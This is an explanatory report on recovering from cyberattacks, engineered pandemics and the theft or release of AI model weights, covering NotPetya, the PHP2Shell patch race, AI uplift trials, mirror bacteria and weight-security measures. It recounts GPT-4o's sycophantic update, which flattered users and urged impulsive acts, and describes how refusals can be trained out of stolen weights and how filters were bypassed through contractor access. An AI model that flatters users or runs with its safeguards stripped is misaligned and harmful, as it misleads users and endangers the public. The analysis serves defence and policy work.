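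**Stolen data.** A backup cannot undo a disclosure, but the company can change stolen passwords and banks can cancel stolen card numbers, which makes them useless to the thief. Nobody can do the same for a customer's medical history or stolen AI model weights. Criminals sometimes offer to delete the data for a fee, but the victim cannot check that they did. In the Sophos survey, 16% of attacks involved both encryption and theft.

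Intruders who reach industrial control systems can physically damage the equipment those systems run. A water company might reinstall a pump's control software in a day, but if the motor has burned out, the company also has to replace the motor. The pump may run again within days if the company has a spare. Otherwise, the town has to manage without that pump until the manufacturer builds a new motor, which might take ten months.

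Manual controls can help restore service before damaged equipment is repaired. In December 2015, intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. Workers restored it within hours, partly by operating substations by hand. But the intruders had also ruined some of the devices for controlling substations remotely, and the companies were still working under constraints two months later, according to an alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's industrial-control security team.

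### NotPetya

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 spread very quickly, and its damage was slow and expensive to repair. It began in Ukraine, and the US and British governments blamed the Russian military. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not get their files back by paying. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (*Wired*, 2018) reports that it brought down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds. No team of people can detect and isolate an attack in that time, so the recovery condition failed for any machine it could reach.

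NotPetya soon spread to companies that had little to do with Ukraine, including the drug maker Merck and the shipping line Maersk. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

Maersk's chairman later said that its staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. According to Greenberg, Maersk had backups of many individual servers but almost lost the directory that controls who may log in to what, which it needed to rebuild. The company had no separate backup of the directory. About 150 servers each held a copy, and Maersk relied on them to back one another up. NotPetya wiped every copy except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack. Staff carried the data from Ghana to England.

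The 150 copies would have protected Maersk well against ordinary breakdowns, which rarely affect many servers at once. They offered much less protection against an attack that spread through the connections between them. Maersk owed much of its recovery to luck, and its losses were estimated at up to $300 million.

### What AI changed in 2026

Kutscher attributed most successful intrusions in 2025 to ordinary human and organisational failures, and did not consider it a year in which AI directly caused breaches. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using AI agents with software designed for authorised security testing. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold they could use later (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber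 Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

The agency found that the weaknesses attackers used were not new, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. Attackers could now find an unprotected system in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

Faster attacks shorten the recovery window, and more attacks mean more work for each response team. But the AI tools made a lot of noise on the networks they attacked, so defenders could detect them easily. The agency warned that future tools might be stealthier. David Chismon, one of its senior technologists, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences were not yet mature enough to rely on.

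AI has also increased the number of known flaws. The French technology site Clubic reported that organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers have exploited about 1.4% of these vulnerabilities, much the same share as before. If the share has held steady, the number of flaws that defenders urgently need to fix has roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400.

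### A head start for defenders

Finding a flaw makes people safer only if someone fixes it before an attacker uses it. Anthropic considered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, much better at hacking than earlier models. In April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to give them time to secure their software first.

The head start was short, because Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use about two months later, on 9 June. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so the public still did not get the full hacking ability. That month, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was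 unclear. If other developers stay on the trend, defenders may have roughly seven months before similar models are widely available.

Software maintainers have so far fixed few of the flaws that AI has found. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of these flaws, and in November *Infosecurity Magazine* reported on a critical review of it by VulnCheck. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic's programme had reported to maintainers, so only about 4% of the total was marked as fixed. The true share could be higher, because some of the reports may have been recent and some fixes may be missing from the ledger. The ledger also can't show how many attacks the restricted release prevented.

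A model that finds flaws faster does little for software whose maintainers were already short of time. An unfixed flaw is fairly safe while only its discoverer and the maintainer know about it, but someone else with a similar model may find it too, as happened with PHP.

### The race to patch PHP

PHP is a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites. An outside audit flagged one serious flaw in 2024, but nobody then knew how to use it to take over a server. According to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), PHP's developers worried that every available fix would break other software or slow it down, and work on a fix repeatedly stalled.

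On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported that flaw and a related one, after work with AI tools had shown how dangerous the flaws were. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, made a fix its top priority and secretly shared the patches with large web hosts before the public release.

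The flaws stayed secret for most of the 71 days before the release. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the patches. Rumours then spread on social media, and Calif mistakenly published a video that revealed more details. The foundation brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October. A software distributor published the fix that morning before the foundation did, so attackers could study it while most users were still waiting.

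Many organisations did not know whether they needed the PHP patch. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had been installed. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks by the next day, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had succeeded.

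Some later attempts succeeded. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that a researcher recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers he had set up to be easy to attack, and that the security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a claim linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency. Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, reported that the US cybersecurity agency confirmed on 26 October that attackers had exploited the flaws, though the extent was unclear. Two days later, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and reached a network linked to the US government.

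There were real victims, but not the wave of mass break-ins that many experts had feared. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, credits both the coordinated release and the luck that the flaws were hard to exploit. It is hard to say how much each contributed. The flaws may not stay hard to exploit, since the head of Trail of Bits says his company has a reliable exploit that it has not released.

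Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. Some organisations probably closed their websites unnecessarily, but on 21 October they could not know how hard the flaws would be to exploit. They could reopen a website the next morning but could not undo a theft of customer records. Closing was reasonable for a site that could tolerate the interruption, but less obviously right for a bank whose customers needed to make urgent payments.

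Researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a patch. In a separate count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000, about 15%, used versions so old that the developers no longer fix them. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the UK agency urged organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. Many of the organisations that spent a day finding out whether they used PHP could not have patched within hours.

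### What could make the damage unrecoverable?

Most victims of a cyberattack can recover because they have clean backups, working equipment and help from people whose own systems still work. A broad enough attack could remove all three.

Many simultaneous failures would overwhelm the people who do the repairs. Suppose a country has 200 specialist teams, and each needs three weeks to rebuild a company's network. If 10,000 companies were hit at once, the teams would need 150 weeks, or nearly three years, to rebuild them all. Many companies would go bankrupt while they waited, even though the damage to each might be repairable. Spare parts would also run short, since a spare transformer shared by ten substations can replace only one failed transformer at a time.

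Damaged backups would make each repair slower or impossible. Kutscher reports that ransomware gangs now deliberately attack backups and the systems that control logins, leaving victims to pay the ransom or rebuild their systems. The Sophos survey suggests these attacks on backups often fail, since two-thirds of victims whose data was encrypted used backups to recover it. Companies can improve their chances of recovery by keeping backup copies that nobody can alter, outside the login system an intruder might take over.

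Responders may also depend on the systems they are trying to repair. A company that stores its emergency plan on its own server can't read the plan when the server fails. The problem is more serious when industries depend on each other. Engineers need phones to coordinate repairs to the power grid, and phone networks need power. Responders can work around these failures with printed plans, radios and manual controls, but only if they have practised using them.

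Even then, people could eventually rebuild the computers, so the permanent losses would mostly come from what happened while they were down. A hospital with fuel for three days of backup power has a recovery window of three days. If engineers restore every file and power line on day five, the repair is complete but too late for patients who needed a ventilator on day four.

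## Could society recover from an engineered pandemic?

Society would probably recover from most pandemics, in that schools, shops and hospitals would eventually work normally again, but the deaths could not be undone. Containment also matters more for pandemics than for most frauds, because an outbreak keeps growing after the person who started it has stopped.

### How an outbreak grows

If cases double every five days, they double six times in 30 days, which multiplies them by 64. Health officials who could have found an outbreak at 10 cases will face 640 a month later, and 40,960 if they miss it for another month.

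A gang of phone fraudsters that cheats ten people a day has cheated 100 people after ten days and 400 after 40, so the same 30-day delay multiplies the harm by only four. The gang has to make twice as many calls to cheat twice as many people. Police can end the fraud by arresting the gang, but an outbreak does not slow down when the person who released the virus is arrested.

How an outbreak grows depends on its *basic reproduction number*, R₀. This is the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune or taking precautions. If R₀ is 3, 100 cases lead to 300 new ones, and those lead to 900. The outbreak shrinks only if each person infects fewer than one other on average, so people must prevent more than two-thirds of the transmissions that would otherwise occur. In general, the share they must prevent is

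1 − 1/R₀

which is half if R₀ is 2 and 90% if it is 10.

Partial measures can reach the threshold together. If R₀ is 3, masks prevent 40% of transmissions, and isolation prevents half of the rest, the total prevented is 70% and each case leads to 0.9 new ones instead of 3. The outbreak then shrinks slowly. If cases would double every five days without these measures, each round of infection takes about eight days, so cases need about 53 days to halve. If the measures prevent 80% of transmissions, cases halve in 11 days.

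An outbreak can no longer be contained once there are too many cases to trace and isolate. Suppose health workers can handle 500 cases at a time and cases double every five days. An outbreak that starts with one person would pass 500 cases after about 45 days, so health workers would have to detect it and get isolation working before then. Doubling the number of health workers would give them only five more days.

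### SARS, COVID-19 and smallpox

| | Containment | Social recovery | Permanent loss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2002–03 | Complete, about eight months after the first known cases | Travel and trade recovered within months | 774 deaths, and lasting illness in some survivors | Roughly $40 billion |
| COVID-19 | Failed | Vaccines from December 2020, and world output above its 2019 level in 2021 | About 15 million deaths by the end of 2021, and lasting illness in many survivors | About $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024 |
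| Smallpox | Complete, with the last natural case in 1977 | Countries could stop vaccinating | About 300 million deaths in the 20th century | About $300 million for the final campaign, from 1967 |

The COVID-19 death toll is the World Health Organization's estimate of deaths above the normal number, and the cost is the International Monetary Fund's projection from 2022.

An outbreak can sometimes be contained even when it is detected slowly, as SARS was. The first known cases occurred in southern China in November 2002, and the World Health Organization did not issue a global alert until March 2003. Health workers still stopped the outbreak because people with SARS mostly infected others after becoming visibly ill, so isolating patients prevented most transmissions.

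People with COVID-19 often infected others before they felt ill. If 45% of transmissions occur before symptoms, isolating every patient the moment they fall ill prevents at most 55%. That is not enough to stop an outbreak from growing when R₀ is 3, however quickly officials detect it.

British regulators authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Vaccinated people could still catch and pass on later variants, but they were much less likely to die. The vaccines helped society recover even though nobody had contained the disease.

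Smallpox was easier to eradicate than most diseases because it caused a visible rash, had no animal host and left survivors immune. But the last person to die of it, in 1978, caught it in a Birmingham building that housed a smallpox laboratory. Laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold the virus, so some people could still cause an outbreak.

### How a deliberate release could differ

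A natural outbreak usually starts in one place. If an attacker started outbreaks in eight places at once, responders would begin three doublings behind, or 15 days in the example above. The affected cities would also be less able to lend one another doctors and equipment.

An attacker could also try again. If each new outbreak needs its own vaccine, and a vaccine takes 11 months, releases every six months would leave responders further behind each time. They would have to find the attacker as well as treat the disease. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on US biosecurity, devotes a chapter to tracing attacks to their source, partly because an attacker who expects to be identified may not attack.

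Finally, an attacker might choose or alter a disease to make it harder to control. Experts disagree about how far anyone could take this. Sceptics argue that strengthening a virus in one respect often weakens it in another, and that nobody can be sure how a new virus will spread among people before it does. Others reply that evolution favours viruses that spread, whether or not they do much harm, so the worst possible disease may never have arisen naturally.

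Much of the disagreement is about testing, because someone still has to find out which of a computer's designs work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can already do some biological design work, which gives more people access to it and lets experts try many more designs. It also predicts that AI may eventually automate laboratory work, which would make testing easier too.

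### The warning about mirror bacteria

The most extreme proposed case is a *mirror bacterium*, which does not yet exist. Many biological molecules have a handedness, like gloves. DNA and RNA are right-handed and proteins are left-handed, as RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) explains. Scientists can already make mirror images of some of these molecules, and a mirror bacterium would be made entirely of mirror-image molecules. In December 2024, 38 scientists, several of whom had previously hoped to create one, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should.

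Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to recognise bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. IFLScience quotes the group's technical report as finding that these mirror bacteria "could broadly evade many immune defenses of humans, animals, and plants". According to RAND, natural predators and most medicines might not work against them. Unlike viruses, many bacteria can multiply outside a host. If mirror bacteria became established in soil and water, isolating patients would not contain them. National Academies slides on the warning describe countermeasures as feasible but probably not enough to prevent widespread harm.

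If the group is right, a single release of mirror bacteria could cause harm that could not be undone. But this is a prediction from chemistry and ecology. ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) reports that the World Health Organization considers catastrophic harm plausible, though no self-replicating mirror organism exists. Mirror bacteria might starve, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. According to the technical report, however, they would grow at normal rates on nutrients that have no handedness. Their spread would therefore depend on how much of that food they found, and the only way to test this directly would be to make them.

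Later responses have mostly aimed to prevent mirror life without stopping useful research. Mirror-image molecules might make good drugs, and the 2024 group wants work on them to continue. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, several US funders have confirmed that they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, while Britain's main research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on potential misuse. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes that scientists and funders agree on an international code of conduct, which could lead to binding rules. RAND argues that secrecy would not work, because the materials are available worldwide, and that the United States needs to cooperate with China.

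The argument for waiting to keep options open applies unusually well to mirror bacteria. Researchers can learn more about the danger without making the organism, and the 2024 group thought mirror bacteria would offer few benefits that mirror molecules could not. Society would therefore lose little by waiting, even if the danger turned out to be much smaller than the group feared.

### How good are the defences in 2026?

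**Detection.** Public health laboratories already test sewage for particular viruses, which can reveal infections in people who have not seen a doctor. *Metagenomic sequencing* reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can also reveal a virus that nobody was looking for. If infections double every five days, sequencing that finds a new disease after 1,000 infections would give about 17 days more warning than doctors who notice it after 10,000. But a new virus makes up a tiny share of the genetic material in sewage, so finding it early takes a great deal of sequencing.

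Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that COVID-19 exposed failures in US monitoring, and they want monitoring to run continuously. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) concludes that the US system is "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat.

The 100 Days Mission is an international effort to make tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. In January, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) called the world's readiness "increasingly fragile" and pointed to weak early detection in the outbreaks of 2025, including mpox, Ebola and measles. According to Health Policy Watch, the secretariat considers the 100-day goal impossible in many regions. The secretariat is also due to close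 in March 2027 (GloPID-R, 2026), after which nobody may be tracking progress.

Even a vaccine that arrived within 100 days could not contain a fast outbreak by itself. If cases double every five days, one case becomes about a million in that time. If other measures slow doubling to every 25 days, cases multiply by 16 in 100 days, but by more than 8,000 in the 326 days that the first COVID-19 vaccine took. Enough people must also be vaccinated. When R₀ is 3, a vaccine that prevents 80% of transmission stops cases from growing only if about 83% of people receive it.

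A good respirator filters out airborne germs of any kind, so it can protect people before anyone has identified the disease. Suppose a country has ten million workers who keep food, water, power and hospitals going. If each uses one disposable respirator a day, they need 900 million for 90 days. Reusable respirators cost more, but ten million of them plus spare filters could last the whole period. Respirators help only if the country buys them in advance and the workers know how to fit them.

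Companies that make synthetic DNA can check whether an order contains dangerous sequences and whether the customer is legitimate. These checks are meant to prevent an outbreak, but companies can also alert the police to suspicious orders. On 5 November the White House issued a new screening policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it as workable but incomplete. From October 2027, researchers with federal life-sciences funding must buy from certified suppliers, and those who break the rules can lose that funding for up to five years. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must generally block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised.

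Privately funded laboratories and individuals are exempt. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to merge two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes similar efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand, and says foreign companies may adopt US rules to keep their American customers.

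Screening is still far from universal. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets for 2030 from the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, which wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Sentinel Bio also wants to keep it unclear which suppliers might miss a dangerous order, because screening by most companies would achieve little if an attacker could easily find the others.

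### Does AI make an attack more likely?

AI models do well on written biology tests. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 beat 94% of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). But laboratory work also takes manual skill and judgement that people usually learn through practice.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI could make up for that lack of practice. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use leading AI models with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the work.

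| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the three | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The AI group also got further through almost every stage of the work, so more of its members might have finished with more time.

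Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, disagree with people who took the trial's result as proof that hands-on skill was the main barrier. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND examined the participants' conversations with the models, and the paper reports that the models often gave wrong advice. In one task, 60 people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials, but 31 of them ended up following a plan that could not have worked. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. Some of the other 31 might have failed even with a workable plan, but models from 2026 no longer make those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial with current models could find a larger effect.

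Studies of planning and computer work have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and outscored experts on three of the four tests experts also took. The UK AI Security Institute, whose *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of testing, found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. As the laboratory trial showed, someone with a feasible plan is still some way from producing a virus.

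Forecasters expected AI to help more than it did in that trial. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people: 30 with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists, who knew most about the work, predicted 40% and were the furthest off.

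The forecasters also estimated the chance that an accident or attack in 2028 would start an outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's results. It was 0.7% when they imagined a future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. At 0.2% a year, the chance of at least one such outbreak in 50 years is about 10%, and at 0.7% it is about 30%. These forecasts are informed guesses about an event with almost no track record, and they predate the reanalysis of the trial.

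Developers have restricted their strongest models because of this risk. Anthropic judged in September that its latest model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) puts the model below the company's threshold for help with new weapons, but "with some uncertainty". Anthropic kept its existing biological safeguards. The public version released in November also has such safeguards, and biomedical organisations can apply for a less restricted version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

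These restrictions also block legitimate research. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, but continued to block work such as virology that could serve both medicine and weapons. A vaccine researcher may need help with that work, which is the reason for vetting users. Neither blocking nor vetting restrains someone who has an unguarded copy of a comparable model.

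### Which pandemics could society recover from?

Societies have recovered from pandemics much deadlier than COVID-19. The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 50 million people, nearly 3% of the world's population, and most countries were functioning normally within a few years. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the 14th century. Governments and churches survived, though Europe took more than a century to regain its former population.

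Modern cities may be less resilient than medieval villages because they depend on specialists who are hard to replace. Suppose a water company needs 60 of its 100 operators to keep the taps running. If 15 are ill and 30 stay home for fear of infection, only 55 are left, so the supply fails and people start to die from causes other than the disease. Protecting the operators would keep the water running even while the outbreak grew. Whether a country could recover from a very deadly disease could therefore depend on whether it had prepared.

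Repeated attacks would be harder to recover from, because each could arrive while hospitals and factories were still dealing with the previous one. Society could still recover by finding the attackers, or by developing vaccines and treatments faster than new diseases appeared.

Neither would be enough against an organism that lived permanently in the environment and evaded most immune systems, as mirror bacteria might. People could protect themselves with filtered air and sterilised water, and researchers might eventually develop effective drugs. But people would also have to protect crops, livestock and the wild plants and animals on which farming depends, and nobody has a way to do that across a continent.

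## What can be done after model weights are stolen or published?

Nobody can reliably take back copied model weights. After a theft or a release, people can still make the model harder to run, and they can protect whatever it might help someone attack. How much these measures achieve depends on what the model can do and how soon anyone can download an equally good one.

### Why nobody can recall a copy

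Weights are an ordinary computer file, though a very large one. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so no missing file reveals the theft. The copy works as well as the original, and there is no sign that it exists while it is on a disconnected hard drive.

Suppose 100 people each have a copy, and investigators have a 95% chance of finding and deleting each one. The chance of deleting all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. On average five copies survive, and anyone who holds one can make more. Even if investigators had a 99.9% chance with each copy, the chance that at least one survived would be almost 10%. Police have much better odds if they reach a thief before the thief shares the file, but even then they could not be sure they had found every copy.

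In February 2023, Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA models with approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them online for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but copies kept circulating.

### What a developer can do with a hosted model

A *hosted* model runs on computers that its developer controls. Users send it requests over the internet and never receive the weights, so the developer can watch for misuse, close accounts or replace the model.

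OpenAI had to replace a version of its GPT-4o model in April 2025, after an update made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, which reduced the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

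The rollback could not help anyone who had already acted on the model's bad advice. OpenAI might have avoided the problem, because some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its automated tests looked good and users who tried the update liked it.

If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, and most people would probably have switched to it. But anyone who preferred the faulty version could have kept it. Publishing a replacement therefore works for defects that users dislike, but attackers can keep using an old version that has abilities they want.

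Misuse of a hosted model is usually less dangerous than the same misuse of a stolen or published copy, because the developer can cut off access to the hosted one. OpenAI counts monitoring as a possible safeguard if it can stop malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. Suppose a criminal uses a hosted model to attack 50 companies a day, and the developer closes the account after ten days. The criminal has attacked 500 companies and has to find another way to get access. With a private copy, the criminal could attack more than 18,000 in a year. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that it had disrupted every case of misuse in its latest threat report, though the report could include only cases the company had detected.

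A company also has to detect unauthorized access before it can withdraw it. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of the model's hacking ability. The contractors did not take any weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but that the contractors had been able to reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

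Anthropic took much longer to notice another mistake. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), about 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models from May 2025 to April 2026 without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped them from recording suspicious requests. Anthropic later searched the saved conversations and found no sign of concerning misuse. If a contractor had obtained workable instructions for a weapon, closing their account would not have erased the instructions.

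### What makes a theft serious

The theft of model weights irreversibly changes who has the model's capabilities. The owner loses a trade secret at once, but any harm to others comes later, when someone uses the model. That harm could range from a fraud that a bank refunds to an epidemic that kills a million people. The irreversibility of the theft is therefore weak evidence of how serious it is.

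How much harm stolen or published weights can cause depends mostly on the model's abilities. The LLaMA leak is not known to have caused any major harm, but those models were much weaker than the best hosted ones of the time. A model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would be far more useful to a thief.

Running a large model also takes expensive hardware. According to Tunguz, an investor who writes about AI, the Chinese company Moonshot published an open-weight model in July, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). If each parameter takes one byte, the file is 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 20 data-centre chips with 140 gigabytes each. Few criminals own that much hardware, so they would probably have to rent it from a company that could refuse or tell the police.

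The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) says takedown requests are more useful against large models because these are more likely to run in commercial data centres. However, hardware is only a temporary obstacle. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the best models' performance within about a year.

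Stolen or published weights often come without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 for selected users and Claude Fable 5 for everyone, with extra safeguards on Fable 5 to block high-risk biology and hacking tasks. Both use the same weights, so a thief who copied them would get the model without the extra safeguards. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, which does change the weights, but someone who holds the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing.

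### Could a developer stop the theft in time?

In the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues studied how developers could protect their weights. According to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, they identified 38 attack methods and estimated which attackers could carry out each. The attackers ranged from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations.

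The RAND team also defined five security levels. A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs, and one at level 3 can keep out organised cybercriminals and some insiders. Level 5 is meant to withstand a state that has made the theft a top priority. In 2026, researchers published a first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a detailed standard for level 5.

Developers have not reached that level. In its *Risk Report* of February 2026, Anthropic said it aimed to protect its strongest models against most attackers who do not work for a state. That aim excluded states that target the company, about ten other groups with similar resources, and sophisticated insiders. In August, Anthropic added that no leading developer could stop such attackers, as rud.is reports. Anthropic knows more about its own security than about its competitors', so its claim about them is less authoritative.

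One of Anthropic's defences is to limit how fast data can leave its most sensitive systems. A 2.8-terabyte file would take about 37 minutes to copy at 1.25 gigabytes a second, but more than three days at ten megabytes a second. The recovery window for a theft of weights closes when the thief has a complete copy, so the slower rate gives the security team days to respond instead of minutes.

Three days may still be too short. In the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days. A developer that monitors outgoing data should notice a large transfer sooner, but a thief could copy the weights slowly enough to avoid attention.

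As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of its most advanced models' weights. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because thieves have good reason to stay quiet and developers may not know about a theft. The EU code requires developers to report a theft to the authorities within five days, but not to tell the public.

A recent break-in at Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, came closer than most to the theft of a leading developer's weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the intruders took datasets and "other AI-related data", but does not report that they took any such weights.

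Greig also describes a more common crime, in which thieves steal a company's login details and run AI models at its expense. Some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day. That access is much easier to take back, because the victim can cancel the stolen credentials.

### Copying what a model does

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without taking its weights. In *distillation*, developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies often use this technique on their own models. If a laboratory collects 100,000 of a hosted model's answers to programming problems, it can train its own model to give similar answers. The new model will not be identical to the original and may lack its safeguards.

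On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Two days later, Anthropic published a threat report that named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the laboratories it accuses of copying its models (The Next Web, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*). Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.

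Distillation is easier to interrupt than a theft of weights because the copier has to keep querying the model. rud.is reports that Anthropic counts distillation as a successful attack only if someone collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to substantially improve a model at high-risk tasks. A developer that notices after 2,000 transcripts can close the copier's accounts, but it can't withdraw a model the copier has already trained.

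Anthropic also makes its transcripts less useful for training. Users see a summary of the model's reasoning, and a smaller model paraphrases much of the text that Fable 5 writes between actions. When Anthropic's researchers trained other models on real transcripts, these defences clearly reduced the models' gains in programming and hacking. The results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic does not consider the defences very robust against someone deliberately trying to get around them.

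Better defences against distillation could make stealing the weights more attractive. Anthropic expects this to happen as it closes other ways of using its models without safeguards. A thief might also take the methods used to build a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that someone can pass on such a method in a short conversation, which a limit on outgoing data would not prevent.

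### How soon do others catch up?

A stolen model gives a thief less of an advantage once anyone can download one that is equally good. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and measures how long open-weight models take to match the scores of the best closed models, whose weights are private. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a similar estimate for hacking from the UK AI Security Institute. A third analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compares results on 17 tests, some with private questions.

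| Measurement | How far open models lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, hacking, August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 months |

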